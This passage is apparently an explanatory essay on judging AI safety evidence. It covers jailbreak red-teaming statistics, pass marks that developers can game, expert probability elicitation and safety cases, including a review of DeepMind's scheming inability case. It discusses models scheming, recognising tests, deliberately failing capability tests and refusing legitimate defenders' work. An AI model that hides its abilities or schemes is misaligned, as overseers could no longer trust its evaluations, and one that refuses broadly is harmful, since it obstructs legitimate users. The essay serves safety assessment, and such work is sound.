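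An unclaimed prize for breaking an AI system is weak evidence of safety unless the developer knows how many hours people spent trying. Someone with a working attack may also keep it secret, especially if it is worth more than the prize. Competitions produce more data, and Gray Swan counts 19 of them and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. But when contestants copy each other's ideas, their conversations provide much less evidence than the same number of independent attempts would.

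OpenAI first described Astra's safeguards on 1 September, two days before release. The headline result in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The post does not state how many people did the red-teaming or how long it lasted.

According to the system card, part of the automated red-teaming took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, counting only the time spent running the model under attack. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), and it added protections against them. Four private red-teaming firms, which could see some of the safeguards' decisions, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's testers may have succeeded because they had better access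 or made more effort, or their jailbreaks might not have met the criteria set for the outside firms. OpenAI's summary doesn't show which explanation is correct, so it would be a mistake to treat the firms' results as four independent confirmations that no serious jailbreak existed.

### What 3,000 hours without a success support

Suppose that a red team searches for 3,000 hours and finds no universal jailbreak. If each hour has the same independent chance of success, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of

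3 / 3,000 = 1 universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours

Whether that is reassuring depends on how hard real attackers will try. Suppose they spend a total of 10,000 hours a year, with the same skill and access as the red team. The clean result is then consistent with as many as 10 universal jailbreaks a year, the first after about five weeks. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor with no prior knowledge would give the system a 3,000 / 13,000, or 23%, chance of getting through the year without a universal jailbreak.

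To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a universal jailbreak is below 1% a year, the red team would have to search for 300 times as long as attackers do in a year. If attackers spend 10,000 hours a year, that is 3 million hours, or about 1,500 people working full time for a year. The 3,000 hours would be enough only if all the world's attackers together spent 10 hours a year.

A jailbreak leads to severe harm only if the attacker goes on to do something harmful with it. If only 1 in 1,000 universal jailbreaks led to severe harm, 3,000 hours of red-teaming without finding one would be just enough to support a 1% yearly limit on the risk of severe harm from such jailbreaks. Red-teaming doesn't measure that fraction, so someone has to estimate it from what attackers want, what else they need and how quickly the developer would notice.

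Once an attacker posts a universal jailbreak online, thousands of people can use it without having to find one themselves, which raises the chance that at least one of them causes severe harm.

Testers also share methods. If the 3,000 hours came from 30 people who each spent 100 hours on the same published tricks, their work could amount to as little as 100 hours of distinct searching. The limit would then weaken from 1 jailbreak per 1,000 hours to 1 per 33 hours.

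Attackers also improve. If new AI tools make them ten times as productive, their 10,000 hours are worth 100,000 of the red team's. Even without new tools, the chance of success per hour may rise as people build on each other's work. An attack that takes 4,000 hours to develop cannot turn up in a 3,000-hour test, but attackers who pool 10,000 hours could develop it. The limit of 1 per 1,000 hours therefore applies at best to one team's methods at one time.

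### Estimating the flaws left unfound

The rate at which a red team finds new flaws gives some indication of how many remain. A discovery curve plots the number of different flaws found against the effort spent. Suppose a team finds 20 flaws in its first 1,000 hours, 10 in the next 1,000 and 5 in the third 1,000. If the number keeps halving, further searching will turn up 5 more in total (2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625 and so on), so the team has already found 35 of 40.

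The overlap between two independent teams gives another estimate. Ecologists count the fish in a lake in this way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose that team A finds 20 flaws and team B finds 15, of which 10 are on both lists. Team B found half of A's flaws, so if it was equally likely to find any flaw, it found about half of all of them. The estimated total is

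20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams have found 25 different flaws, which leaves about 5.

This estimate can be badly wrong when some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose the system has 100 flaws, 20 easy and 80 hard, and each team finds 15 of the easy ones and 4 of the hard ones. On average, the lists will have about 11 easy flaws in common and hardly any hard ones. The formula then gives a total of about 32 flaws, with 5 still unfound, when about 73 are actually unfound.

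Teams that read the same papers or use the same attack software will have the same problem. If the teams divide the work, their lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high.

A discovery curve can also mislead because it flattens when the team's methods produce fewer new results, even if someone with a new method could find more failures. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison, the expert had to invent an attack for the later system, and a curve based on known attacks would not have predicted it.

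Both estimates also require someone to decide when two attacks exploit the same flaw, which is hard for a neural network because there may be no faulty line of code to point to. Neither method works if the teams find nothing. Even a good estimate gives only the number of flaws, not their severity, and the last one left could be the worst. The estimates are most useful as a warning. If two capable teams each find 15 flaws and have only 2 in common, many more almost certainly remain, unless the teams split up the work.

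### Pass marks

There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI. Regulators and developers who want a simple threshold for deployment, such as that the system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a red team's harmful requests, would therefore need to justify the figure they choose.

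One possible justification for a 5% pass mark is that serious misuse takes many steps. Suppose an attacker needs ten separate pieces of help, and each request independently has a 5% chance of succeeding. The chance of getting all ten on the first try is about 1 in 10 trillion. But an attacker who can try each step 15 times has about a 1 in 500 chance, and one who can try 60 times has a 62% chance. A 5% pass mark therefore makes sense only if the developer can detect and block people who keep trying.

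The result also depends on which harmful requests the testers choose. OpenAI's system card contains enough results to apply the 1 in 20 mark to Astra several times.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Harmful requests not refused | Below 1 in 20? |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, severe biological risk | 1.8% | Yes |
| Jailbreaks, high biological risk | 2.7% | Yes |
| Jailbreaks, moderate violence | 5.3% | No |
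| Jailbreaks, cybersecurity | 8.5% | No |
| Biological requests chosen by SecureBio | 17.1% | No |

The first four rows are for the model without its production safeguards. SecureBio, an outside tester, had a version with safeguards and still got more answers, presumably because it defined harmful requests differently. The figure for violence is also too imprecise to be conclusive, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.2% to 7.5%.

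A developer could meet the mark without making the system any safer. A system that answers 50 of 500 difficult requests has a failure rate of 10%, which is too high. Adding 600 crude requests that it always refuses lowers the rate to 4.5%, which is low enough. An average can also hide a complete failure on one topic. If each topic has the same number of requests, a system that refuses everything on 24 topics and answers everything on a 25th has a failure rate of only 4%. The developer could also lower the rate by hiring a weaker red team, allowing it fewer tries, or counting each attempt separately. Astra's 8.5% failure rate over 15 attempts in the Gray Swan test is too high to meet the mark, but its rate per attempt would probably meet it.

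Training on the test is harder to detect. A developer can teach a model to refuse a known set of jailbreaks while leaving it vulnerable to new ones. OpenAI guarded against this by taking half of its fixed jailbreaks from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. This is a good precaution, but one company's attacking models may still resemble each other.

A model can also score well on these tests by refusing more requests of every kind, including legitimate ones. OpenAI acknowledges that this may explain some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model. In SecureBio's test, Astra refused more harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol but allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, compared with 99% for Sol. Broad refusals make misuse harder, but they also obstruct people who protect others. For example, defenders write trial exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. Astra completed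 2.4% of tasks that involved writing one with its normal safeguards, and 92% with the special access that OpenAI gives to approved defenders.

A better pass mark would set a separate limit for each kind of harm, fix the number of tries and the attackers' access, and require new attacks for each test and continued answers to harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a public index that already scores refusals of harmful requests together with answers to harmless ones.

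A minimum search time might suit the purpose better than a success rate. The UK AI Security Institute argues that safeguards won't prevent all misuse but can delay when dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available, giving society time to prepare. Hours of expert effort at least roughly measure that delay, whereas a 5% success rate could mean a delay of a few minutes.

### Refuting a claim cheaply

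The best defence of red-teaming is that it can disprove a safety claim quickly and cheaply. It takes 3 million tests without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 in a million, but one expert needed only 10 minutes to refute the claim that a leading system could withstand attempts at biological misuse. FAR.AI refuted a similar claim about one of Grok's safeguards for $24. A developer can reproduce a successful attack the same afternoon, without anyone first having to agree on a probability. By contrast, there may be no evidence against an expert's estimate of the probability of a rare disaster until the disaster happens.

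Red teaming also shows the developer what to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) observe in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Fixes don't help with models that people have already downloaded, so red teams have to test downloadable models before release.

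Developers can make better use of this strength by stating claims that a red team could refute. For example, outsiders can check the claim that "a skilled team with ordinary customer access will not find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons within 500 hours" with a known amount of work, and one success would refute it. "The safeguards are robust" is too vague to check in this way. If the claim survives, the decision-maker still needs to know how hard real attackers would try and how much harm a success would do. The UK AI Security Institute has published an example of how a developer could use red-team results to estimate the risk of deployment, but the estimates of attackers' behaviour have to come largely from expert judgement.

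## Probability estimates from experts

Expert judgement is needed to estimate the risk of catastrophe as well as attackers' behaviour, because the AI catastrophes that people most fear have never happened and there are no accident statistics for them. *Expert Elicitation*, an introduction to formal ways of asking experts, notes that people turn to experts when other data don't exist, so there is usually nothing to check the answers against.

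Expert elicitation produces a probability for a specified event, which a decision-maker can compare directly with a limit such as 1 in 100 a year. If the experts do their job properly, this probability already accounts for their doubts about whether the system is as safe as it looks. The main difficulty is judging whether the estimate is accurate.

### One elicitation, step by step

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly every answer from a small study of how much language models help cybercriminals. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a research organisation.

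The researchers first defined the event as a cybercrime group sending targeted fake emails to a company in the S&P 500 (an index of large American companies), installing malicious software, and then spreading through the company's systems to steal data or money or collect a ransom. The definition still left gaps, and participants asked how good the company's defences were, how long the group had, and whether the AI could solve a given problem once or every time. The researchers later discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

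Next they broke the event into a causal chain. The expected damage per year is

groups × attempts per group × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × damage per success

where *p*₁ is the chance that the emails give the group access, *p*₂ the chance that its malware then works, and *p*₃ the chance that it then reaches its goal. For example, 10 groups might make 20 attempts each, with chances of 20%, 25% and 40%. That gives 200 × 0.02 = 4 successful attacks a year. If AI raises the malware step from 25% to 50%, the damage doubles.

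Experts have to estimate each step's probability assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an AI model is equally likely to be good at all three steps, with a 90% chance of success at each, or bad at all three, with a 10% chance at each. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. The correct probability that all three steps succeed is the average of 72.9% and 0.1%, or 36.5%. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, although a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

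The experts then estimated the malware step, starting from a 25% chance of success without AI. They looked at five hacking exercises, which the fastest human teams had solved in times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each exercise, they estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest one its AI could solve. Each expert wrote down a figure alone, read and discussed the others' figures and reasons, and then revised. This is a variant of the Delphi method, which usually keeps experts anonymous so that nobody defers to the most senior person.

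By revising their estimates, the experts corrected at least one apparent mistake. For the easiest exercise, one expert lowered an estimate from 75%, far above everyone else's, to 30%. But the experts had worked in two groups, and by the fourth exercise the groups' estimates had diverged. Three people in one group settled on 55% to 60%, reasoning that many criminals have limited skills and such an AI would make up for that. Two in the other settled on 33%, reasoning that real malware work is much messier than an exercise. The five estimates average 48%, which none of the experts gave. Discussion had produced agreement within each group without any new evidence about who was right.

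Overall, the experts estimated that the AI of early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that an AI able to solve all the exercises would raise it to 40–65%.

A single probability doesn't show how uncertain the expert is. In a larger study that December, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked experts for four figures: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the first two. For one ransomware scenario, each expert had to give 50 such sets of answers and then do a second round. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part.

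To combine the experts' answers, a computer picked an expert at random, drew a value for every step from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. Using one expert's ranges for all the steps preserves correlations between that expert's answers, such as pessimism about one step and the next.

Murray and colleagues used a language model playing five different experts to produce estimates for all nine of their scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, where human estimates were also available, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which estimates are closer to the truth. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right.

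### Equal weights and Cooke's method

Murray and colleagues gave each expert in the December study the same weight. The main alternative, Roger Cooke's classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, which have known answers. These questions come from the experts' own field, but the experts don't know the answers when they are asked. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

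These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, the intervals should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. With *n* questions, the mismatch is

2*n* × the sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where *s* is the share of true answers that fell in an interval and *p* is the share that should have. The statistical accuracy score is the probability that an accurate expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance (from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). A second score, information, is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The two multiplied together determine the weight, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get none.

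Suppose three experts answer ten calibration questions and then estimate the yearly chance of a disaster. The information scores and final estimates are invented, and the accuracy cut-off is 0.05.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Information | 1 | 2 | 3 |
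| Weight | 57% | 43% | 0 |
| Estimated chance of disaster | 1% | 0.2% | 10% |

Expert C gave narrow ranges that missed the true value six times in ten, so C's estimates get zero weight. The combined estimate is 0.66%, compared with 3.7% when all experts are weighted equally. A limit of 1% a year would fall between the two estimates.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested the method on 33 professional studies in other fields. They weighted experts by their performance on about 80% of each study's calibration questions, then checked the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that multiplies accuracy by information. They did so because their ranges were about twice as informative, although their accuracy was about a quarter lower. This trade-off matters in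 safety work because an overconfident range can do more harm than a vague one.

The method also needs calibration questions that resemble the real one. An assessor could ask AI experts to predict next month's test scores or the number of jailbreaks participants in a competition will find. Nobody has shown that people who make these predictions well are also good at estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

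### Studies of catastrophic risk from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

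Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, soon after the survey, so the 0.3% estimate was quickly out of date. A single forecaster who gave both 0.3% and 1.5% must have thought there was at most a 20% chance of AI reaching that level in time, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%.

AI's skill in virology may not by itself multiply the risk by five. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains that a forecast of what will happen if a condition holds is not a forecast of what that condition will cause. If AI masters virology early, it will probably also be better at everything else a terrorist might need.

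The study is more useful for comparing safeguards, since errors that affect both sides of a comparison partly cancel. The median expert thought the risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It would fall to 0.4% if developers kept their models closed and protected them against jailbreaks, and the law required companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders.

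*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher estimates from a much larger panel of 272 experts, surveyed in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks. For weapons and cyberattacks it was 21%, or 12% assuming cost-effective countermeasures.

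These numbers can't be added together. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated, and they never asked the experts for the combined probability.

The studies' estimates differ partly because they define catastrophe differently. Saeri and colleagues counted a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Cyberattacks already cost the world about $500 billion a year, according to the estimate Anterola and colleagues used, so an expert could give a high probability based on financial losses alone. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. A regulator who quotes "the experts' probability of catastrophe"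 without the definition could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Differences in definition don't fully explain why experts' estimates vary. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity that recruited 170 people, half of them superforecasters and half specialists. They all answered the same questions, first alone and then again after discussion within their own group. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. A gap this wide can reverse a decision. In Jones's model of a single gamble on faster growth, the highest risk worth taking is 1.9% when γ is 3, so the gamble is worth taking at the superforecasters' estimate but not at the specialists'.

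### The record on AI progress

Superforecasters have a poor record on AI, although their earlier record of being right made it natural to side with them in 2022. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

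| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd: AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic would have $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Median AI researcher in December 2024: AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | September 2026 |

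Alexander adds that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI forecasting systems now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but they have also underestimated AI progress.

Some caution is needed because these misses are not independent. Todd traces many of his own errors to only half believing that the 2024 speed-up in AI progress would last. One such mistake, shared by many forecasters, could produce a whole table of misses. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have much effect on GDP or employment. They were wrong about what AI could do, which doesn't show that they were wrong about how likely a given ability is to lead to disaster.

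A safety estimate deserves little trust if it assumes that some ability is years away. An assessor can avoid much of this problem by asking experts for the risk at stated levels of capability, as the Forecasting Research Institute did, and then testing the model to see which level applies. The estimate should lapse once the model passes the highest level the experts considered.

### Rare events, volunteers and interests

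Weather forecasters learn from their mistakes because they find out every day whether it rained. Hardly anyone gets that kind of feedback on catastrophes. If an expert assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and the true probability of each is 1 in 100, there is still a 37% chance that none of them happens and the expert's error goes unnoticed. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 such forecasts without a disaster to rule out a true probability of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to support 1 in 1,000. Nobody has a record like that, and success at forecasting events that happen a third of the time is weak evidence of skill at forecasting events that happen once in a thousand years.

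*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests partial checks, such as varying each input to see how much the result changes. These checks can show which judgements affect the result most, but a risk model can pass them all and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

The panels are also unrepresentative. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 20% completed the survey. Other participants volunteered. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and that experts may be especially worried about their own specialty. A developer that chooses its own panel could easily bias the result in the other direction.

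Developers' staff are a harder case because they know the system best but also have an interest in deploying it. Todd found that company leaders were among the best forecasters of progress, despite years of complaints that they were exaggerating, which is a reason not to simply exclude staff. But those forecasts are a poor guide to how staff will judge safety, because companies gain from talking up what their models can do and, when seeking approval, from playing down what could go wrong. A reasonable compromise is to let staff present evidence to the panel and answer its questions, but to leave their probabilities out of the combined estimate.

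### Hidden judgements

These faults are serious, but a deployment decision that excluded expert probabilities would still rely on similar judgements, because every other kind of evidence depends on them. Someone has to choose the prior belief in a Bayesian test, decide how often a world model could be wrong, or guess how hard attackers will try. A developer who says that a model's abilities fall short of "meaningful uplift" has also judged a probability, but in a form nobody can check. Murray and colleagues argue that specific numbers let experts pinpoint where they disagree, as the two groups in the malware study did.

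This is a good argument for writing judgements down, but doing so doesn't make the resulting number reliable enough to justify deployment by itself. A precise-looking figure can also discourage people from asking where it came from.

Suppose five experts estimate the yearly chance that the example agent causes severe harm, and answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 10%. The median, 0.5%, meets the 1% limit, but the mean, 2.3%, exceeds it. The mean is the better guide to expected harm if all five are equally credible, because the median would stay the same even if the fifth expert were certain of severe harm. Since the choice of rule can change the decision, a regulator should choose how to combine the answers before seeing any of them, and require the developer to publish each answer with its reasons. Without the fifth expert, the mean would be 0.4%, so the decision here depends on one person.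 The next step is to find out what that expert is worried about and whether a test could resolve it.

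## Safety cases

A safety case sets out the steps of the safety argument, along with the proofs, test results, red-team findings and expert estimates that support them. A developer can follow up a single expert's worry only if it is clear which of these steps the worry threatens.

### The parts of a safety case

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. The claim the developer wants to establish is at the top. The sub-claims below it together imply that claim, and each branch ends in evidence, such as a test report. The argument is the reasoning that connects each level to the one above.

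Each connection also needs a side-claim to justify it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who claims that no new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack would do more than $1 billion of damage in the week after its detection. Nobody can measure this directly, so the developer instead claims that no earlier new kind of attack did that much damage in a week. This substitution needs the side-claim that past attacks are a fair guide to attacks that use AI. Developers can easily leave such a side-claim unstated, even when it is the weakest part of the argument.

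A short safety case for the example agent might begin with the claim that the chance of severe harm in a year is within the agent's 1% limit. The developer splits this 1% equally among accidents, misuse and misalignment. The argument is that the chance of any severe harm cannot exceed the sum of the chances from these three routes, and the side-claim is that there are no other routes.

| Part of the case | Evidence | A possible doubt |
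|---|---|---|
| Accidents: below 1 in 300 a year | A proof that no shutdown command can get past the program that filters the agent's commands | The agent could disable a hospital's computers in another way, such as by filling up their disks |
| Misuse: below 1 in 300 a year | 3,000 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak, and an estimate of attackers' effort | Attackers may have better tools than the red team |
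| Misalignment: below 1 in 300 a year | 3 million tests without a severe harm | The model may have recognised the tests |
| Side-claim: no other routes | A search for hazards by outside engineers | Several agents together might cause a harm that none would cause alone |

The case fails because its misalignment sub-claim allows a chance of about 9 × 10⁻¹³ per task, but 3 million clean tests support a limit no lower than 1 in a million, about a million times too high. Readers would not have seen this gap if the developer had reported only that it tested the agent extensively.

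The doubts in the last column are defeaters, which Barrett and colleagues divide into three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a log showing that the agent once took a hospital ward's computers offline. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as the software that judged the tests having missed most failures. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the claim. For example, the 3 million clean tests might be genuine but still be poor grounds for trusting a model that recognised they were tests.

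In Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues apply, developers first build the positive case and then search for defeaters, which are doubts about it. They can refute a defeater, change the system or the argument to remove it, or record it as a residual doubt if it is minor and somebody has explicitly accepted the risk. If a defeater remains unresolved, the claim it targets counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it in the argument. The aim is a case challenged so thoroughly that no credible remaining doubt could change the decision.

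### Nuclear origins and the Nimrod disaster

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* recounts that Britain formally introduced safety cases in 1965 for its nuclear industry. Other British industries adopted them later, including offshore oil and gas after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. With safety cases, the regulator sets goals and each operator must show how its own plant meets them. This flexibility is a large part of their appeal for AI, where a detailed rule book would soon be out of date.

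The best-known failure of a safety case concerns a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, the Nimrod XV230. It caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had most probably touched a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet that should have identified this danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors. The people responsible for it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for over 30 years, and they treated the work largely as paperwork.

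Haddon-Cave also concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. His inquiry is therefore evidence against writing safety cases as a formality, more than against safety cases themselves. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" to remind their authors to look for danger. Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected the idea, but in 2024 Joshua Clymer and co-authors revived a version of it for AI, suggesting that decision-makers review a risk case alongside the safety case.

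Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, argued in 2011 that people who have to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Leveson wanted analysts to try instead to show that the system is unsafe.

Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will be biased and try to balance this by having other people argue against the developers' case. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, who may argue one-sidedly because a prosecutor argues the other side. The team that wrote the case challenges it first, followed by colleagues who did not work on it and then outsiders. They cite a missile defence system whose outside reviewers found that it could launch a missile by accident.

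Challengers can also look for common faults in reasoning. For example, "uplift" might have a stricter meaning in the top-level claim than in the tests supporting it, or the designers of a test might have assumed the inability that the test is supposed to establish.

The comparison with a court is somewhat too favorable, because outside reviewers of an AI system often see only what the developer chooses to publish, whereas a prosecutor can obtain documents and question witnesses.

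### Arguing that a system lacks a dangerous ability

In 2024, Clymer and co-authors described one of the first methods for AI safety cases. The developer defines the whole system, including the people and software around the model, and lists the outcomes it must avoid. The developer then breaks the system into parts and assesses the risk from each part alone and from the parts acting together. Buhl and colleagues took their definition of a safety case from Britain's Ministry of Defence and focused on how companies could use safety cases to regulate themselves and how governments could use them to regulate companies.

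The simplest type of argument, inability, holds that the system could not cause the harm even if it or its users tried. There are three other types. Control arguments hold that safeguards would stop a capable system from doing harm, trustworthiness arguments hold that the system can be trusted not to do it, and deference arguments hold that credible AI advisers judge the system safe.

Suppose that a developer wants to show that the example agent cannot help criminals take over a hospital's network. An inability argument has four steps:

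1. To take over the network, the criminals would need help with certain tasks, such as finding an unknown flaw in its software.
2. Any system that could give this help would also solve a chosen set of test exercises.
3. Testers made a serious effort to get the agent to solve the exercises. They gave it good tools and extra training, and switched off its refusals.
4. The agent failed.

One kind of argument in a safety case is that an agent lacks an ability because it failed exercises it would have solved if it had the ability. The cyber misuse case that Barrett and colleagues studied contains an argument of this kind. One claim near the bottom of its tree of claims is that the system scored no higher than an apprentice-level baseline on a set of exercises in finding software flaws.

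Step 4 is easy to check, so most of the doubt concerns steps 2 and 3. Criminals might improve the agent with data that the testers don't have. An average score might hide one outstanding ability, and testers under pressure might choose unsuitable exercises. The agent might also do badly on purpose.

That last possibility can ruin the argument. Say an assessor starts with a 20% belief that the agent has the ability, and an agent that has it and tries would fail the exercises only 5% of the time. An agent without the ability always fails. After a failed test, the chance that the agent has the ability is

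(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1.2%

If there is an even chance that a capable agent would hide its ability, it would fail the test 52.5% of the time, and the same calculation puts the remaining doubt at 11.6%. This doubt is almost ten times larger, even though the test result is the same in both situations.

Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. Barrett and colleagues thought one might be enough for the models of early 2025 but expected later models to need stronger arguments. For cyberattacks, an inability argument already fails for a model like Mythos 5, which attacked a real software project during a test.

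### An outside review of a DeepMind case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. It then cited tests as showing that Gemini lacked sufficient ability in at least one of these.

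Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's case that its model is unable to scheme. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the case for being unusually open about its structure and some of its weaknesses, and for testing the model's ability to scheme, which avoids having to prove that its intentions are good. The reviewers also found that much of the case's claim was undefined.

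DeepMind had not said what counts as severe harm, so the reviewers defined it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. They could not tell whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools and long-term memory. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a few DeepMind teams or by all of Google's 185,000 or so employees, some of whom maintain software that billions of people use. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

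They objected mainly to the argument's first branch. DeepMind reasoned that normal oversight has prevented all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers found no case studies or detailed threat models behind this and described it as an intuitive analogy. They gave two counter-examples in which nobody at the company needed stealth to cause the damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of over $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, a bad software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

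The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's claim was about deliberate harm. But the CrowdStrike outage shows that a single change can pass ordinary checks and do severe damage. A scheming model with permission to make such a change might only need to make it look like an honest mistake, which probably takes much less skill than a long secret campaign.

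The reviewers add that developers have commercial reasons to improve some of the abilities that an inability case assumes the model lacks. Situational awareness, for example, makes an assistant more useful. An inability case should therefore specify which observations would invalidate it, so that people don't keep relying on it after the model has been changed or replaced.

### Adding up the doubts

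Even when every step of a safety case looks convincing, small doubts can add up to a large one. Barrett and colleagues showed this with a fragment of the cyber misuse case. The fragment's claim is that the developer would take the AI system offline within seven days of the start of a new type of attack. Three sub-claims support it: the developer would detect the attack within a day, then reassess the safety case within a set time, and take the system offline within a day of finding that its top claim no longer held. Each sub-claim has its own evidence and a side-claim about that evidence. Another side-claim is that the three stages follow one another without delay. The argument needs all seven of these components.

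If the components are independent, the confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each:

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₇

For 95% overall, each component needs a confidence of 0.95^(1/7), or about 99.3%.

Assurance 2.0 also offers a more cautious calculation, the sum of doubts. The doubt about a component is 1 minus the confidence in it, and the confidence in the whole is at least

1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₇)

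where each *d* is one component's doubt. A total doubt of 5% leaves about 0.7% for each component, so the answer is again 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the sum of doubts gives a valid lower limit even when the doubts are related.

To illustrate the calculation, they assumed confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in the three sub-claims. If the side-claims are certain, multiplying these confidences gives 43% confidence in the whole argument, while adding up the doubts gives a lower bound of 30%. An argument can therefore be more likely to fail than to hold even when each of its sub-claims is probably true.

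Complete safety cases have many more components than this fragment.

| Number of components | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall | Overall confidence if each is at 99.3% |
|---|---|---|
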